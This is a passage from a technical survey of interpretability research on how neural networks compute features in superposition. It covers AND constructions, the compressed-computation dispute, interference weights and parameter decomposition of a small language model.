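The autoencoders trained on GPT-2's predictions and later activations provide some evidence that coarse latents can be adequate. In layer 6, an ordinary autoencoder had separate latents for "by" in narrow contexts such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by". The corresponding latents in an autoencoder trained this way responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts, yet the model's loss was no worse. But rare distinctions have little effect on average loss, and other latents could have supplied the missing context. A more direct test would be to replace the context-specific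 part of the activation while keeping the general signal for "by".

Pairs of features that almost never appear without each other in ordinary text are the hardest to test, because treating them as one feature or two could lead to the same predictions on nearly everything the model normally processes. Researchers can write artificial prompts that contain only one of the features, but the network may handle such unusual prompts differently.

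## Comparing theories of computation with trained weights

Interventions on activations can show that later layers use a feature, but not how the network's weights produced it. Most of the toy models described so far only store features. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, as when it recognizes the phrase "social security".

### Why computing differs from storing

When a network only stores features, interference causes errors in the values read at the end, where a ReLU can remove small false signals. A network that computes with features applies the nonlinear step inside shared neurons, so the step acts on a sum of features. Suppose one neuron outputs ReLU(f₁ + f₂), but the task is to find ReLU(f₁) and ReLU(f₂) separately. If f₁ = 1 and f₂ = −1, the neuron outputs 0, and no later step can recover ReLU(f₁) = 1 from this neuron alone.

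Elhage and colleagues first trained a toy model with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons only to reproduce its input. When the neurons had biases, training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The researchers therefore switched to computing the absolute value, a task that needs the nonlinearity and that a network can perform as ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f).

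### All pairs of features from a few neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a network that must compute the AND of every pair of input features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the AND is 1 only if both features are 1. A single neuron can compute the AND of features f₁ and f₂ as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). With 1,000 features, giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons.

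The construction lets pairs of features share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are. To read the AND of two features, one averages the neurons whose subsets include both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each includes any given feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons then include both features of a given pair. If only those two features are active, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If one of the two is active along with an unrelated feature, only the ten or so neurons that also include the unrelated feature output 1, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. If neither is active but two unrelated features are, the average is about 0.01.

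Smaller subsets reduce these errors but leave fewer neurons for each pair. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can keep every error below a chosen ε with a width of roughly 1/ε², multiplied by a power of log m. The proof requires on/off features and a fixed limit on how many are active at once, and it describes only how the width grows for very large m. Its log factor is log⁸ m, which for 1,000 features is about five million, ten times the number of pairs. The example above suggests that sharing neurons starts to reduce the required width at smaller m for typical pairs, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

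This version gives each feature its own input. If the inputs are already in superposition, the width one layer needs grows roughly as √m. In a deep network, interference would build up from one computation to the next, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that reduce it. The required width then grows roughly as m^(2/3).

### A limit set by the number of weights

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) ask how small such a network can be. They consider an architecture that can compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs with the right weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to specify the list.

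Specifying one of the 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 features takes about 19 bits, so specifying 1,000 ANDs takes about 19,000. If each weight holds eight bits, the network needs almost 2,400 weights, or a square matrix with 49 neurons on each side. In general, the weights need at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits, so square matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight need at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. This limit applies to any activation function, even if no more than two input features are active at once and the network is allowed some errors.

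A network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features of this kind. It could store exponentially more, because storage requires only nearly perpendicular directions. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this maximum, computing m′ features with about √m′ log m′ neurons. It makes no errors as long as the number of active features stays below a fixed limit.

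Hänni and colleagues need far fewer neurons for their version with separate inputs, but this doesn't contradict the limit, because they compute the AND of every pair and so their weights don't have to specify a list of pairs. The weights that read the layer determine which ANDs are used, and Hänni and colleagues don't count those weights. For a trained network, the limit suggests that the number of separately computed features depends on the number of weights rather than on how many directions fit into a layer. This is only a rough guide, because features that follow a regular pattern may take fewer bits to specify than an arbitrary list.

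### ANDs in a random layer

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of sparse on/off features from an untrained ReLU layer, if the layer is wide enough and has normally distributed random weights and no biases.

One can read the AND of features 1 and 2 by grouping neurons according to whether their weights for the two features have the same sign or opposite signs. The average activation of the same-sign group minus that of the opposite-sign group, after rescaling, gives the AND. With weights of variance 1, if only feature 1 is active, both groups average 0.40 and the difference is zero. If both features are active, their effects add up in the same-sign group and partly cancel in the opposite-sign group, so the averages are 0.80 and 0.33.

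A successful probe for a combination such as "in French and about sport" doesn't show that the network learned that combination. The network may have learned only the two separate features, and a random mixture of them would have been enough for the probe to succeed. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why Marks (2024) could probe language models for arbitrary logical combinations of concepts. A probe on a layer with random weights would give a baseline for such results.

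### The compressed-computation dispute

These constructions show what weights could do, but they don't show what training produces. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a small trained network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. It had 50 ReLU neurons and received 100 features with values between −1 and 1, most of them zero on any given input. For each feature f, it had to output f + ReLU(f). A fixed random embedding placed the features along 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection carried the input past the neurons to the output.

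The obvious solution uses one neuron each to compute the ReLU of 50 features and ignores the ReLU of the other 50. Ignoring a feature's ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6 when that feature is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss than this on sparse inputs and used several neurons for each feature, which looked like computation in superposition.

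Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the task contained something its designers had not intended. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular. If G is the matrix of their dot products, the residual connection delivers Gf instead of f, and the neurons have to make up the difference. Their actual target is

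ReLU(f) + Mf, where M = I − G.

The off-diagonal entries of M have a typical size of 1/√1000, or about 0.03, so each output should include a small amount of every other feature.

Bhagat and colleagues removed the embedding and trained 50 neurons directly on this target, which reproduced the original results. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. When they used random matrices, the advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. To check whether the mixing had merely helped training find a good solution that would also work without it, they removed the mixing from a trained network and continued training. The loss went straight back to the baseline.

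A short calculation shows that the failure without mixing was unavoidable. The last layer is linear and takes input from only 50 neurons, so all its outputs lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space. If only feature j is active, with value 1, the target is a unit vector along axis j, and the squared error is at least 1 minus the squared length of that vector's projection onto the subspace. Over the 100 axes, these squared lengths add up to 50, so the errors add up to at least 50, whatever the neurons compute. Computing half the features exactly and ignoring the rest also gives a total of 50. When each feature is active on 2% of inputs, allowing for several active features at once lowers this limit by less than 1%. Superposition therefore could not have noticeably reduced the squared error, for the same reason that it doesn't help with storage when the decoder is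 linear.

Mixing lowers the limit because it makes the targets larger along some directions of the output space and smaller along others. A network can then reproduce the targets along the 50 directions where they are largest, and dropping the rest adds less error. With entries of about 0.03, the lowest possible error falls by roughly a third. Bhagat and colleagues also found that the neurons mostly read and wrote within the 50 dimensions where M has positive eigenvalues and the mixing therefore reinforces the input, which is consistent with this explanation.

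Weights built by factorizing M, without using the trained weights, beat the baseline over a range of mixing strengths but did not match the trained network. The trained network's exact solution is therefore still partly unexplained, but there is strong evidence that the advantage came from the mixing.

### A shared code under a different loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(f). When trained on the usual squared error, their network again computed only half the features. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error instead.

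A higher exponent penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones. If half the features have an error of 1 and the rest have none, the average squared error is 0.5, the same as if every feature had an error of 0.71. The average fourth power is 0.5 in the first case but 0.25 in the second.

With an exponent of 4, the network computed all 100 features about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly. To check whether the original embedding mattered, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored it without the residual connection and found the same solution.

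In this solution, each feature strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, which the researchers call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The input weights fall into two clear groups, averaging 0.34 for neurons in a feature's codeword and −0.02 for the others. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the best available substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none.

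To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the feature, the researchers took the activations that one feature produced in its codeword and moved them to the codeword of another. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the largest output was then the second feature. This result is not very surprising, because the output weights for a feature are largest on its own codeword. Rebuilding the network from a simple description is a harder test:

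| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained input weights, with a scaled pseudoinverse as output weights | 1.15 |
| Trained codewords, with only two different input weights and a scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Hand-designed codewords of five neurons with small overlaps, built the same way | 1.12 |
| Hand-designed codewords before the researchers reduced their overlaps | 1.67 |
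| Half the features computed perfectly, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

Given the codewords, three numbers specify the rebuilt networks: two input weights and the scale of the output weights. The small remaining gap comes from variation in the individual weights, which the researchers only partly explain. For example, neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller input weights.

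With the shared code, the network computes every function approximately but makes many small errors, which the fourth-power loss gives little weight to. An active feature's output averages 0.81 of the correct value. With 50 neurons, achieving this for 100 features produces false signals in the inactive outputs, with a root mean square of at least 0.08 of the active feature's value. When one feature has the value 1, the total squared error is then at least 0.69, compared with an average of 0.50 for the solution that ignores half the features.

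Whether this counts as success depends on how the outputs are used. Hänni and colleagues require every error to stay below a limit, and a loss with a high exponent comes closer to that standard than squared error does. A later nonlinear layer might also filter out small false signals, which would make the shared code useful even with an ordinary final loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test this, and their network has only one hidden layer. They also trained a version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, which spread its error evenly too, but they did not check it for codewords.

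### Interference weights

Overlapping directions also make it harder to interpret the connections between features. Suppose one layer writes feature i along the direction wᵢ, and a later feature should respond to the earlier ones with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on. A simple way to achieve this is to read along the vector r = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …. If all directions have length 1, the actual connection from feature i is

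r · wᵢ = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ), summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the real connection, and the sum comes from accidental overlaps. For example, suppose the connections to three features have intended strengths of 1, 0 and 0.2. If w₁ has a dot product of 0.3 with w₂ and −0.2 with w₃, and w₂ and w₃ are perpendicular, the actual strengths are 0.96, 0.3 and 0. A researcher would see a connection to the second feature that serves no purpose and miss the real one to the third.

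Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the accidental part of a model's weights "interference weights". In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, they studied these weights in the ReLU toy model, where the entries of WᵀW are the connections between input and output features. Each feature should connect only to itself, so the off-diagonal entries are interference. They trained a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions and plotted a histogram of these entries, coloured by how much removing each one changed the loss.

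The histogram resembled one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), which showed the connections from a Hebrew-text feature to the output tokens in a one-layer language model. A second comparison used pairs of models trained from different random seeds. In the toy models, real connections were clearly positive in both models of a pair, while interference in one did not predict interference in the other. The language models had shown a similar pattern. This is what one would expect if real connections depend on the task and interference depends on how each model happens to arrange its features.

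The match is only visual, and the researchers could make choices that improved it. For example, they stopped training the toy model early because this made it look more like the language model. The simple toy model also failed to reproduce the overlap in size between the real and accidental connections of a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text). A more elaborate toy model did produce such an overlap, but the researchers found no settings that kept all the desired properties once training was complete. Olah and colleagues present the work as very preliminary and ask readers to treat every claim with low confidence.

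*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model's strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Because both ends of the connection are tokens, the example doesn't depend on a dictionary having found the right features.

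The researchers then rewrote the whole model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. They estimated how much each connection changed the model's predictions and removed those with the least effect. Removing 70% increased the loss by only 0.01 nats (the loss was about 3.3 at the end of training). Connection size was a much poorer guide to what they could remove. Some of the largest connections were useful, though, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

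Filtering out interference still left a complex model. In a random sample, almost half the connections reduced the loss on average, and tens of percent did so by a statistically significant margin. At that rate, even a very small model would have tens of millions of connections to interpret. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and learned features are the wrong units for describing the computation, and that other units would need fewer connections.

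### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition looks for such units in the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each part measures how far the incoming activation extends along v and writes that amount along u. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows the method to handle superposition. Since many sums give the same matrix, the method also requires that only a few parts matter on any one input. Removing any combination of the others, completely or partly, should leave the output unchanged.

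*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) turned this requirement into a training procedure. For each part and each input, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The procedure multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with importance 0 may disappear entirely, while one with importance 1 stays as it is. Training keeps the output close to the original and penalizes high importance.

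One test of the method used ReLU toy models with five features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten. The columns of the weight matrix W are the feature directions, and each column matters only when its feature is active, so the method should split W into its individual columns. It recovered them with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths correct to within about 1%. In the smaller model, it had 20 parts available and left the 15 unnecessary ones close to zero.

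This problem is easier than recovering features with a sparse autoencoder. Each feature enters the toy model through its own input, and the decomposition can use the weights attached to that input. An autoencoder is given only the activations after the features have been mixed.

A second test added an identity matrix in the middle of the model, where the features are already in superposition. The method split this matrix into two parts in the smaller model and ten in the larger one, matching the number of dimensions in each. This is correct for a layer that passes everything through unchanged, but it shows that the method identifies the operations a layer performs rather than the features it carries.

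The researchers also decomposed Braun's network of 50 neurons, with the residual connection still in place. They found one part of the input weights for each of the 100 features, while the output weights behaved as a single block. This is weaker evidence of recovery, because they were not sure beforehand how the output weights should decompose. An earlier version of the method had split those weights into about 100 parts. Finding a part for each feature doesn't show that the network computes 100 ReLU functions, since the mixing term explains the network's advantage.

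Olah and colleagues question the assumption that the weights are a sum of separate parts. Suppose two features share a dimension in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and a layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this. If each feature contributed its own weight of 2, the total would be 4. A decomposition could treat the shared weight as one part. But when features overlap less neatly, they may share only some of a weight, and the correct parts are less clear.

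### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied an improved method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The earlier method removed unimportant parts at random, and the new one also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains against it. The researchers allowed 38,912 parts for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. About 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were active on each token.

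In a separate comparison, they varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number. The number in use, counted somewhat differently than before, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and neither sparsity nor accuracy changed much. With transcoders, which predict an MLP's output, the number of latents in use instead grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

The difference comes from the method's requirements. A transcoder can split a latent because the specialized latents that don't fit an input stay inactive. If a parameter decomposition did this, the specialized parts it marked as unimportant would together distort the output whenever the procedure left them in the weights. The stable count is good evidence that the method avoids this kind of splitting, but like agreement between training runs, it does not rule out a mistake that recurs every time.

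Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of one such mistake. Some parts seemed to be involved in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation was positive or negative along v. A sum of separate operations can still have the form uvᵀ, so the basic requirements don't always separate them. The researchers added a penalty on parts that are important on many inputs to encourage the method to separate such operations, but they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

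The decomposition also loses some of the model's performance. The original model has a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.72 for the decomposition with all its parts and 2.94 with only the parts of non-zero importance. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

The most serious failure appeared when the researchers searched longer for harmful combinations of removals. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original predictions and those of the altered model:

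| Steps in the search for harmful removals | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A divergence of 25 or 40 means that the predictions no longer resemble the original ones. The search could change each part only as far as the method had marked it unimportant, so some combinations of these parts are not safe to remove.

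Interference could explain part of this. Suppose 10,000 unimportant parts each shift an output by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that they cancel. Removing a random half leaves a typical shift of 0.5, but removing all the downward ones leaves a shift of 50. An adversary can therefore do great damage by removing parts that hardly matter individually. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such removals is not necessarily desirable, but they offer no agreed level of robustness at which a decomposition becomes trustworthy.

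A network with a known shared code would make it easier to tell harmless interference from a wrong decomposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on their network. If the method works, it should find one part of the input weights for each feature, concentrated on the five to seven neurons in that feature's codeword.
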